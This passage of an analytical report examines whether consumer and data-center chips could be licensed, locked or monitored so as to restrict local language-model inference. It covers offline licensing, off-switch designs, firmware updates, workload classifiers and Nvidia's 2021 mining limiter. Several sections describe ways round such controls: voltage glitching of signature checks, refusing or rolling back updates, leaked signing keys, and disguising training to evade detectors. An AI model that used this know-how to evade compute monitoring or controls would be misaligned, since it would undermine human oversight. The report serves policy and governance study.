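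Ordinary processors make up a larger and slower group, and 32 GB of memory is again a realistic minimum. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 37.38 percent of Steam users have exactly 32 GB, which is 49 million people on the cautious base and 104 million on the larger one. Microsoft says that people use more than 1.4 billion Windows devices. Most consumer laptops have only 8 or 16 GB, according to Ackerman, but if one in ten non-gaming PCs has 32 GB, that adds about 112 million. The range is therefore 49 million, counting only Steam users on the cautious base, to 216 million, counting the larger base and the non-gaming PCs. Many of these PCs also contain a capable graphics card, so adding this range to the total in the table would count them twice.

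### How far back usable hardware goes

AppleInsider's *You can run AI models on that Intel Mac Pro* (October 2026) reported on ToshLLM, a project that runs language models on Intel-era Macs with AMD graphics cards. ToshLLM uses Metal, Apple's interface for programming graphics chips. Apple sold its last Intel Mac Pro from 2019 to 2023 and offered AMD cards with 32 GB of memory per processor, enough for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits. The old Mac Pro runs models more slowly than a new Mac Studio, but it costs nothing for someone who already owns one.

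An independent project got language models running on these machines, which Apple did not design for that purpose and no longer sells. The number of capable devices can therefore grow without anyone buying a new one, so a count based on what today's popular programs support will be too low.

Supported Nvidia hardware goes back even further. *Hardware support*, a documentation page for the popular local-model program Ollama, lists Nvidia GPUs with a "compute capability" (a version number for the chip's features) of 5.0 or higher. The oldest gaming cards in that group, such as the GTX 750 Ti, date from 2014 and can hold only very small models in their 2 GB of memory. Nvidia's Tesla P40, a server card from 2016, is also supported and has 24 GB. Its memory bandwidth of about 346 GB per second limits it to at most roughly 210 tokens a second for a model with 3 billion active parameters.

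### Which machines have security features

Almost all of the capable devices can check that their firmware comes from the manufacturer, but far fewer can prove anything about themselves to an outsider.

| Device class | Root of trust | Signed firmware | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia gaming cards from 2016 on | Yes, for checking firmware | Yes | Not offered |
| Older Nvidia gaming cards | Partial or none | Partial or none | None |
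| AMD gaming cards from about 2017 on | Yes, for checking firmware | Yes | Not offered |
| Apple silicon Macs | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the device and its system settings, when an organization manages the Mac |
| Intel Macs with Apple's T2 security chip | Yes, in the T2 | Yes | Not offered |
| Intel Macs without a T2 | None from Apple | Partial | None |
| Windows 11 PCs, including RTX Spark laptops | Yes, usually with a trusted platform module | Usually | Yes, of the software that loaded at start-up |
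| PCs from before about 2013 | Often none | Often none | Usually none |
| Nvidia data-center cards, H100 and newer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia data-center cards from 2016 to 2020 | Yes, for checking firmware | Yes | Limited or none |

The gap matters most for gaming PCs, where the graphics card does the inference but only the PC's trusted platform module can attest. The module can report which operating system started, but not what the card is computing. Windows 11 officially requires such a module, and 73.17 percent of Steam users run Windows 11. Many of the others have a module too, but nothing requires them to use it. PC owners can usually turn off Secure Boot and install Linux, and owners of Apple silicon Macs can also choose to start an operating system that Apple did not sign.

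### Who knows where the chips are

No public registry lists AI chips and their owners. Aarne and Petrie propose one, run by an international body, that would cover chip factories and relevant chips and data centers. It would help inspectors find AI chips without built-in controls and notice if someone stockpiled them in an unregistered data center. The proposal covers only some of the most powerful chips.

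For data-center chips, the sellers' own records could be a starting point. According to its annual review, Nvidia earned $194 billion in data-center revenue in fiscal 2026, about 90 percent of its total, and expects Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to be among the first cloud buyers of its next generation. It now reports sales to the largest cloud and internet companies separately from sales to other data-center customers. Such concentrated sales would make the census that Aarne and Petrie imagine easier. The records become less reliable when a customer resells the hardware or buys it through a front company, as did the smuggler that CNAS described.

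Gaming cards pass through many more hands. Nvidia sells a chip to a company such as Asus or MSI, which builds the card and sells it to a distributor, which supplies a retailer. Each company knows its own customer, but nobody has to link the card's serial number to its eventual user. Some buyers register for a warranty or sign in to the manufacturer's software, but the card works without either.

Apple knows more about its customers because most Mac owners sign in with an Apple account, which the company can link to a serial number. These customer records are private and don't show which programs someone runs.

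Resale removes much of the remaining information about who owns gaming cards. After the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped relying on graphics cards in September 2022, miners sold large numbers of them second-hand, including many 24 GB RTX 3090s. Even if a retailer kept the original receipt for one of these cards, it shows the miner who bought the card new, not the current owner.

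## How would on-chip licensing work?

If chips stopped working without a fresh license, a regulator with no list of chip owners could make the owners come forward. A license requirement is also harder to evade than a shutdown command, because owners control every connection to their machines. They could block a command, but blocking a license would leave them with a chip that doesn't run. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

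Researchers usually call the scheme *offline licensing*, because the chip can check a license without an internet connection. The owner could download the license on one computer and carry it to another on a USB stick.

### From request to shutdown

The scheme relies on digital signatures. The issuer, probably a government agency, signs each license with a *private key*, which is a secret number. The chip holds the matching *public key*, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one. Owners can therefore read a license but can't write their own or change its terms.

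Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out a minimal version for existing data-center chips. A license in this design is a small signed file containing the ID of one chip, a license number, and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal timer. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a typical rate for an Nvidia H100, that allowance lasts a little under seven days. The process runs as follows:

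1. The owner reads the chip's ID and sends it to the issuer, through an automated service or even by email.
2. The issuer decides whether to approve the request, then signs a license for that chip.
3. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that the ID matches, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is genuine.
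4. The firmware records the license number in memory that the owner can't alter, adds the allowance to a counter, and lets the chip run normally.
5. The counter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts until it has another valid license.

The chip ID stops an owner from running a thousand chips on one license, and the rising license numbers stop anyone from reusing a license.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they roughly measure time in use and every AI chip can count them. But an hour of gaming uses up about as much of the license as an hour of inference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a license that counts arithmetic operations instead. An expiry date would be easier to understand, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't change. Graphics cards ordinarily have no such clock, and a PC's owner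 can set the PC's date back.

Petrie's design suits servers better than home computers, because any unused allowance is lost when the chip loses power. A server may run for weeks, but someone who shuts down their PC every night would need a new license every day. The safest place to record license numbers is a bank of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each license blows one fuse, 100 fuses would last a server almost two years at one license a week. A PC that starts once a day would use them up in just over three months.

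For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie suggests that the firmware generate a request containing a random number each time the chip starts. The issuer signs the request and sends it back. An old reply won't match a new number, so the chip doesn't have to store past licenses. But the owner has to contact the issuer every time they turn the computer on.

According to Petrie, a chip needs signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure permanent memory. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has all three but doesn't specify how much of that memory is free. None of these features fully protects against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Petrie thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That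 difficulty offers some protection in data centers, but much less on a gaming PC with a single card.

Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand program, which lets buyers of certain Xeon server processors activate additional features after purchase. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as a precedent, and Ansari notes that RAND's 2024 working paper drew the same comparison. The program is good evidence that a manufacturer can sell a processor with some functions locked and unlock them later.

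Intel's locks show that a chipmaker can license individual features, but they are weaker evidence that licensing could restrict inference. Intel built the locks into the processors before selling them. It uses them only for optional extras, so a customer who pays for none still has a working processor. A license that could disable the whole chip would give the owner a much stronger reason to break the lock.

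### Three ways to build the meter

Ansari compares three designs for measuring a chip's use and enforcing a limit. The cheapest adapts the performance counters that chips already contain. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power, and new firmware could compare their readings with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. The design would suit domestic rules for cloud companies that cooperate. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly rate firmware licensing in general as easy to deploy but low in tamper resistance.

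*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the license check across many security blocks on the chip. Each block has a circuit for checking signatures, made of about 9,000 logic gates, and a small random-number generator. At four transistors per gate, a block needs just under 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

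Each block controls a small operation that the chip can't work without, such as routing data at a junction. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit number. The issuer has to sign a license for that number before the block will work. An old license could be reused only if its number came up again, and even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^25. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Examining a block under a microscope wouldn't help an attacker forge licenses, because the block contains only the public key.

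Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit for a block that must also resist voltage glitches and attackers who measure its power use. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't rule out the design, since even blocks ten times as large would take up only about 5 percent of an H100. The more serious limitation is that the blocks, like any new circuit, can't be added to a finished chip.

The flexHEG design puts the check outside the AI chip. A sealed enclosure holds the chip and a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, which sits between the chip and the rest of the computer. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read, so it can stop the chip by cutting off the flow. It could also block the chip if the owner skipped a required firmware update, which Petrie and colleagues suggest might come every three months.

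The enclosure could contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. The system would then erase its secret keys or destroy the chip with a surge from charged capacitors. Similar enclosures already protect some specialized security processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. An AI chip is harder to seal because it produces so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200.

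Parts of this design could go into existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor, and building the enclosure around a whole tray or rack. A gaming PC that runs a model by itself doesn't send its work through a network card, so replacing the card would do nothing. Someone would have to open the PC and seal the graphics card in a new case with its own cooling.

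Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, each with at least one of four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Design | What it adds | Ansari's rating (April 2026) | Retrofit to chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | New firmware | Requires R&D, as a form of on-chip metering | Possible in principle, if the maker signs an update |
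| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of blocks of about 40,000 transistors each | Requires R&D | Impossible |
| FlexHEG | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D | Possible for some servers, impractical for home computers |

The rating for counters is more pessimistic than Petrie's 2024 estimate that a robust firmware license would take about six months to develop, partly because counting clock cycles is easier than counting arithmetic operations securely. Ansari also rates licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as near-term, as long as it doesn't have to withstand a government with physical access to the chip.

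### A year of inference is very little arithmetic

A license that counts operations needs a limit, and most limits in AI regulation so far concern training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model presumptively has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For comparison, suppose someone runs a model with 3 billion active parameters, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, day and night for a year at 50 tokens a second. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so the total is:

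*3 × 10^9 parameters × 2 operations × 50 tokens per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^18 operations*

This is about 10^19 operations, or a millionth of the EU threshold. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would need ten times as many. An AI agent that used the smaller model would also need ten times as many if it read about nine tokens of files and web pages for every token it wrote. Either could still run for 100,000 years before reaching 10^25 operations.

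The issuer could set a much lower annual limit, but one low enough to stop the model would also stop many people's games. If a game runs an RTX 3090 at a third of its rated speed, 220 hours of play in a year (a little over four hours a week) use as many operations as the whole year of inference.

Ansari cites a similar warning from the researcher Puri that lowering compute thresholds to block attacks from very small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a developer could also evade a per-chip cap by splitting a large training run into pieces that each stay under it. People who run models at home wouldn't need to do this, because each conversation is already a separate small job.

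A license that counts clock cycles avoids these problems because it runs out after about a week of any use. But it can only switch the whole chip on or off, so its effect on inference depends entirely on whom the issuer refuses a license.

### An expired chip could still run a model

In RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, a GPU with an expired license keeps running at 1 percent of its computational performance. This would make a training run impractically slow, but it could have almost no effect on one person using a chatbot, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chatbot responds to a single user.

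The table shows the effect on an H100, using Petrie and Aarne's figures of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second and about 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Each entry is the maximum for one user, with weights stored at 0.54 bytes each.

| State of the H100 | 3 billion active parameters | Dense model with 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1,850 tokens/s | 185 tokens/s |
| Arithmetic at 1%, memory at full speed | 1,850 tokens/s | 185 tokens/s |
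| Arithmetic and memory both at 1% | 19 tokens/s | 1.9 tokens/s |

The first two rows are the same because the H100 has so much spare arithmetic capacity. At 1 percent of that capacity, it can still do about 20 trillion operations a second. That is enough for 3,300 tokens a second from the smaller model, and the memory can't deliver weights that fast even at full speed. The owner would notice the difference mainly with long prompts. Processing a 10,000-token prompt would take at least 3 seconds, up from about 0.03.

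A gaming card has less spare arithmetic capacity, but the result is similar. An RTX 3090 running at 1 percent of its rated arithmetic speed could produce up to 60 tokens a second with the smaller model and up to 6 with the dense one.

If the firmware slowed the chip by lowering its clock speed or pausing it 99 percent of the time, memory traffic would fall as well. The H100 would then have about 30 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, less than an ordinary office PC. Real speeds can be as low as a third of the maximum that bandwidth allows, so the smaller model might produce 6 tokens a second, which is roughly reading speed. At that rate, a reasoning model that needs 20,000 tokens to finish would take almost an hour. That delay would deter many users, but not those who can leave a job running overnight.

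Companies that serve many people at once would lose far more. They process requests from many users in each pass, so arithmetic speed does limit them. For the smaller model, that limit would drop from 330,000 to 3,300 tokens a second across all users.

Petrie's design halts the chip completely, which would work against a single user too. But on a gaming PC, the graphics card usually also draws the screen. If the card halted, the owner might see nothing and have to request a new license from their phone. A manufacturer would probably want to leave a basic display mode running, and would then have to prevent anyone from running a model in it.

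### Licensing an AI agent

A license could specify a model as well as a chip. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose such licenses for AI agents already in use, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. People the agent affects would contribute units of a special currency for or against letting it run. A formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, which favors broad support over wealth. In their example, five supporters who give 4 units each, 20 in total, win by 100 to 36 against one opponent who gives 36.

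If the supporters win by a large enough margin, the issuer signs a license that specifies the model's identity, a compute budget, start and end dates, and a policy. More support can increase the budget, up to a safety limit that contributors can't change. The device deducts each inference from the budget and halts when the budget runs out or the license expires. It doesn't need to contact the issuer while the agent is working.

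The proposal assumes that the chip can refuse unlicensed work, that a flexHEG-style processor can enforce the safety limit, and that the device can produce trustworthy evidence of which model ran and how much compute it used. Chandra and colleagues write that hardware-enabled mechanisms "now prototype" this kind of enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with Ansari's finding, four months earlier, that the main components had no working prototypes.

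The proposed license also requires a budget in units that the hardware can measure. The suggested units are arithmetic operations, tokens, running time and uses of outside tools. A GPU could realistically measure operations and running time. Tokens and tool use are harder because they are concepts in the program that runs the model, and the GPU only receives a series of calculations from that program. To count them, the hardware would have to control the program too. Identifying the model is also difficult when its weights are public, because anyone can quantize or fine-tune them and produce a different file.

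Chandra and colleagues don't present this as a way to control home users, and they list personal assistants and general consumer chatbots as poor fits. They expect a company or public body to take part because a regulator requires it, its members want it, or taking part limits its legal liability. People who run downloaded models privately have none of these reasons to take part.

### Who holds the keys

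Petrie argues that a regulator should decide who gets a license, because a chipmaker might approve too many requests for fear of the bad publicity from refusing customers. The chipmaker could still run the servers that deliver the licenses. It also holds the key that signs firmware, and anyone with that key can make firmware that skips the license check. The system would therefore have to protect at least the license-signing key and the firmware-signing key, whoever issues the licenses.

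An issuer also needs grounds for refusing a license. Petrie suggests that applications could state a chip's owner, purpose and location, which is practical for large companies with known data centers. But a regulator can't verify what millions of people intend to do with their graphics cards. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest approving requests automatically under normal conditions and refusing them if, for example, a chip has moved to a prohibited country. With automatic approval, licensing wouldn't restrict inference on home computers until the issuer began refusing requests in an emergency.

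For international use, Petrie and colleagues consider licenses that need a signature from any one of several governments, from most of them, or from all. A single careless government can leak a key that unlocks everyone's chips if one signature is enough, while requiring every signature lets any government shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A two-thirds rule, which Petrie mentions, reduces both risks. Ansari expects many countries to reject any arrangement that lets a foreign power disable their hardware, and notes that nobody has designed a shared system in detail.

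The damage from a leaked license key depends on where the chip stores the public key. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer can release an update with a new public key and block the old version, but owners who already have forged licenses would have a strong incentive not to install it. In the off-switch design, the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so no one can replace it. A leak would permanently unlock every chip that relies on that key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends splitting signing power among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

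If the issuer loses its keys or closes down, the chips stop working once their licenses run out. The off-switch paper proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and making licenses last long enough, perhaps days, to outlast a network failure. Longer licenses make failures less harmful, but they let a banned user keep using the chips for longer. They wouldn't help someone who turns off their PC at night, because the off-switches lose their allowance when the power goes off. Petrie's firmware could store several unused licenses, but owners could then stockpile them before a ban.

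The issuer would also have to handle a large number of requests. If 132 million gaming PCs each needed one license a day, it would have to sign about 1,500 a second, which is manageable for a large internet service. If each chip had 10,000 off-switches, each needing its own license, it would have to sign 15 million a second.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device whose license lapses could revert to a *baseline ruleset*, a short list of things it always permits, instead of shutting down. The list might include running popular models that the authorities have signed as safe, and any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues add that restricting very small-scale computation is "practically always largely futile", because people who want to misuse it can find unrestricted hardware. A single graphics card in a home computer would fall well within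 the exemption for small groups of chips, so its owner could keep running any model that fits on the card.

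## Can a firmware or driver update lock a chip after sale?

A lock on a chip already sold has to arrive as an update. Nvidia, AMD and Apple could all write one, because they hold the keys needed to sign new firmware for devices they sold years ago. But for the lock to work, the owner has to install the update, the device has to distinguish inference from its other work, and the lock has to withstand owners' attempts to bypass it. The closest precedent is a limiter on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. It lasted less than 20 months, and Nvidia never applied it to cards it had already sold.

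### How an update gets onto a device

A gaming card runs several pieces of code from its maker. A memory chip on the card stores the *video BIOS*, the firmware that starts the card up. Each time the computer starts, the driver loads more signed firmware onto small control processors inside the GPU. The maker could put a lock in any of this code.

Signature checks don't stop owners from using old firmware, because the maker's signature on it is still valid. Rollback protection does, but only after the owner installs an update that raises the minimum allowed version, often by blowing a fuse in the chip. Rollback protection therefore can't force an owner to install a lock, though it can stop them from removing it afterwards.

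According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Nvidia's H100 appears to have rollback protection, though it is probably not secure enough to resist a government. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* describes a similar feature in some gaming cards from May 2021, whose video BIOS does not work with drivers older than a set version.

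Drivers for Nvidia and AMD cards reach Windows PCs through Windows Update, the makers' own apps, or a download from their websites. Video BIOS updates are rarer, and the owner usually has to install them. In March 2021, owners of RTX 30-series cards who wanted a speed feature called Resizable BAR had to find and run the right update program for their card. A lock would be easiest to distribute in the driver, but the driver is also the easiest part for owners to replace. On Linux, AMD's main graphics driver is open source, so anyone could delete a lock from it. AMD would have to put the lock in the signed firmware and wait for owners to install it.

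Apple has more control. A macOS update replaces the operating system, the drivers and much of the firmware together, and Apple's servers have to approve the installation for each Mac. At the default security setting, a Mac with Apple silicon installs only versions that Apple still approves, so Apple can stop owners from going back to an older version by withdrawing its approval. However, owners can lower the setting to run older versions, and a Mac that already has an old version can keep starting it without Apple's permission.

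### What an owner loses by refusing

The drawbacks of refusing updates grow over time. A gamer who keeps an old driver misses security fixes and improvements for new games, and eventually some new games won't run. A Mac owner who stays on an old version of macOS stops getting security updates after a few years, and fewer new apps support that version over time. New programs for running AI models also tend to require newer drivers, but old programs keep working with the models they already support.

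Sony used this kind of pressure in April 2010, when a PlayStation 3 update removed the option to install Linux. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost access to Sony's online gaming network. The choice was easy for most players, who had never used Linux. The US Air Force, which was building a supercomputer from about 1,700 of the consoles, could refuse the update because it didn't need the gaming network.

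The owner of a PC used only for running models can, like the Air Force with its consoles, skip updates for years and lose very little. If one in five owners of the roughly 8 million to 52 million capable machines refused a lock, 1.6 million to 10 million machines would stay unlocked. A maker could discourage refusal by bundling the lock with important security fixes, but people who still refused would then have unpatched computers.

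A computer that is never online does not receive updates. An expiring license would eventually stop it, but only if its firmware already contained the license check, which would have to arrive in an update. A maker also cannot add an expiry date to drivers that people have already downloaded.

Older devices are harder to reach with an update because their makers have stopped sending regular ones. Nvidia released its last regular gaming driver for the GTX 900 and GTX 10 series in October 2025, and plans to issue only quarterly security updates for them until October 2028. AMD moved its Polaris and Vega cards, most of which date from 2016 to 2019, to a reduced schedule in 2023. Apple announced in 2025 that macOS 26 would be the last version for Intel Macs. The companies keep their signing keys and could still publish a special update for these devices, but most owners would have no reason to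 look for it because it would only add the lock.

### How a device might recognize inference

The driver sends work to the GPU as a stream of small programs, called *kernels*, which don't have to be labeled as coming from a language model. A lock would have to detect language model work from its pattern or from a list of known programs.

A chip's arithmetic can suggest that it is running AI. A model writing text repeats almost the same series of matrix multiplications for every token, often dozens of times a second. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that suggests measuring the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A high share points to AI, but games that use neural networks could also have one.

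Memory traffic is another clue to whether a chip is running inference or training. During inference, a dense model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits reads the same 16 GB or so for every token and writes very little. Training also changes the weights, so Scher and Thiergart list weight changes in memory as a possible way to tell the two apart, though they say it is unclear how a monitor would do this or how reliable it would be. They also note that power use is higher while a model reads a prompt than while it writes the answer.

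Games also read memory in repeating patterns, because they reread many of the same textures for every frame. Mixture-of-experts models read memory less regularly than dense models, because they use different weights for different tokens. A lock tuned to today's dense models might therefore miss mixture-of-experts models, which run best on home computers.

An *allow list* avoids this guesswork because the chip runs only code that an authority has approved. Scher and Thiergart's example is approved code for running one model on one type of data-center server, which they think would take two to five years to develop. On a gaming PC, the list would have to include every game, video editor and scientific program. Many games also send code to the driver, which compiles it on the player's machine, so the authority would have to approve the compiler or somehow check its output. The PC would become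 something like a games console, which runs only software that its maker has signed.

A *block list* forbids certain operations and permits all others. Scher and Thiergart consider one that blocks backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how to change each weight. They rate its feasibility as low, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years, and warn that it may be impossible because backpropagation's mathematics is so similar to that of other work. Blocking inference would be harder still, because inference has no special step like backpropagation and consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which many other programs need.

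### How accurate the detectors are

Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy for classifiers that detect training, not inference, in cooperative data centers. The classifiers used data on power, network traffic, and processor and memory use. In April 2026, Ansari found tests against evasion lacking. Researchers have since begun such tests, but only on attempts to hide training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, on nine Nvidia GPU models, including three gaming models. Every Nvidia GPU since the 2016 generation provides these readings without slowing down, so a lock wouldn't need new sensors. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

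Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then developed 20 families of disguises for training workloads and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It averaged 92.2 percent, but fell below 90 percent on five families and to about 43 percent on the hardest.

In this study, a classifier trained on a single gaming card was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-center chips, and results also transferred poorly from one gaming card to another. When the researchers included ordinary runs from the same GPU model in the training data, accuracy on new ordinary runs reached 100 percent. Nvidia could therefore overcome this obstacle by spending the money and effort to collect such data for every card it sells.

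False alarms are a bigger problem on home computers than in data centers, where the operator can ask the customer what a flagged job was. The classifier mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. If a detector of inference made mistakes at the same rate, a single check of 132 million gaming PCs, none of them running inference, would wrongly slow about 4 million of them and make any games they were running stutter.

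Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a detector can recognize inference. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. This is good evidence that inference has a recognizable electrical signature, at least on one data-center chip whose user isn't trying to hide the workload.

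The probe was external because an owner who controls the software can forge the chip's own readings or replay old ones. A firmware lock could avoid some of this risk by taking the readings itself, without passing them through the owner's software. The probe would require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, which rules it out for homes.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The improved classifier caught at least 99 percent of attempts using three of them and 48 to 88 percent of attempts using the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

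A slowdown like that is expensive for a company training a large model, but a home user might hardly notice it. If disguising inference cut an RTX 3090's speed by 69 percent, a model that normally generates 190 tokens a second would still generate about 59. None of these experiments tried to disguise inference as a game, so nobody knows how large the slowdown would be.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests detectors on much longer recordings, 23.4 hours in total, because someone could start and stop a forbidden job during permitted work. Here too, the forbidden job is training, and the permitted work includes inference. All the AI workloads use one model with 168 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the models that a good gaming card can run.

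Telling one kind of inference from another takes more detailed readings. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identified families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. But collecting its data made programs take 13 to 54 times as long, so the monitoring alone would severely restrict use of the chip.

### What the chip cannot see

A chip that recognized inference still couldn't tell whether a person was supervising the model. Suppose a model writes a command that deletes a folder. The user might read the command and decide whether to run it, or a program might run it immediately and send the result back to the model. The GPU does the same calculations to produce the command either way, because other software handles the command afterward.

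The timing of requests is weak evidence of whether an agent is running unsupervised. A person needs time to read an answer and type a reply, whereas an agent often sends its next request within a fraction of a second. But an agent also pauses while it waits for a web page to load or a program to finish, and someone who supervises an agent closely may approve several steps quickly. A rule against unsupervised agents would therefore have to act on the program that connects the model to its tools, which the owner controls.

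Malicious use is just as hard to detect. A lock would need the model's vocabulary to turn the GPU's numbers back into text, then a second model to judge the text and somewhere to run that model. Scher and Thiergart discuss filters like this for the inputs and outputs of models in data centers, and expect that even there it may be difficult to verify that the filters are running properly.

A firmware lock could therefore block all the inference it recognizes, or all inference above some speed. It couldn't block only the harmful part.

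### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too. Many miners used the cards to earn Ethereum by repeating one fixed calculation as fast as possible. On February 18, a week before launching the RTX 3060, Nvidia announced that the card's driver would detect specific features of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half (*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

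Notebookcheck quoted an Nvidia spokesman who said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the video BIOS would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Nvidia also said it would not limit older cards, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that they would keep their full mining speed even with the new driver. The article called this fair to people who had bought the cards for mining, and suggested that slowing the cards after sale might have had legal repercussions.

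Nvidia undermined its own limiter within three weeks of the launch by releasing a test driver for developers that lacked part of it, as Smith (2021) describes in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but many people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked, so the driver restored full speed only in some configurations.

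Nvidia's fix covered only new cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 required a newer driver, so they could not run the faulty one. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject older versions of the video BIOS. Cards sold between late February and mid-May could still run the faulty driver.

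On May 18, Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling wrote that the change applied to newly manufactured cards with a "Lite Hash Rate" label and "not to cards already purchased." The RTX 3080 had been on sale for eight months by then. AnandTech listed no version of the RTX 3090 with the limiter. That 24 GB card is now well suited to running local models.

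Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped relying on graphics cards on September 15. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on October 13 that the latest driver had removed the limit without any mention in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, and found that mining speed rose by 37 percent. According to PC Gamer, miners could by then already get around most or all of the limiter.

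### How far the mining case applies to AI

The mining limiter shows that a chipmaker can ship a gaming card that detects one kind of computation and slows it down without slowing games. It also worked for a while, and in late April 2021 Smith judged that it had been largely effective despite the faulty driver. But Nvidia never tried to add it to cards already sold, so the case doesn't show how many owners would have installed such an update.

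Ethereum mining was also much easier to recognize than inference. Miners earned nothing unless they computed the exact function the Ethereum network required, so Nvidia could look for a single algorithm and let many other currencies be mined at full speed. AI developers release new models every few weeks, often with new kinds of layers, and a user's program can do the same calculations in different ways. A lock on inference would need regular updates, which owners who had stopped updating would never get.

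Halving the mining speed hurt miners because they mined for profit. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could earn around $5 a day. At that rate, the card would earn back its $329 list price in 66 days, but at half the income it would take at least 132. Someone who uses a local model to draft emails isn't trying to earn back the price of the card, and might hardly notice the same slowdown.

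However, miners had unusually good reasons to defeat Nvidia's limiter, because a large mining operation could earn thousands of dollars a day by doing so. Most people who run a model at home have much less to gain, and many would probably give up if the model stopped working after an update. A lock on inference could therefore reduce casual use even if determined users defeated it. A government could also require a stricter lock than the one Nvidia built for commercial reasons.

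### How long a lock would last

Scher and Thiergart think it could be "very difficult" to secure firmware restrictions on existing hardware against people who want to defeat them. They expect this to be especially hard without expiring licenses, which would force frequent updates. However, they assume an opponent with the resources of a leading government and physical access to the chips. The owner of a gaming PC is a much weaker opponent, so their judgment doesn't show that a lock would fail in most homes.

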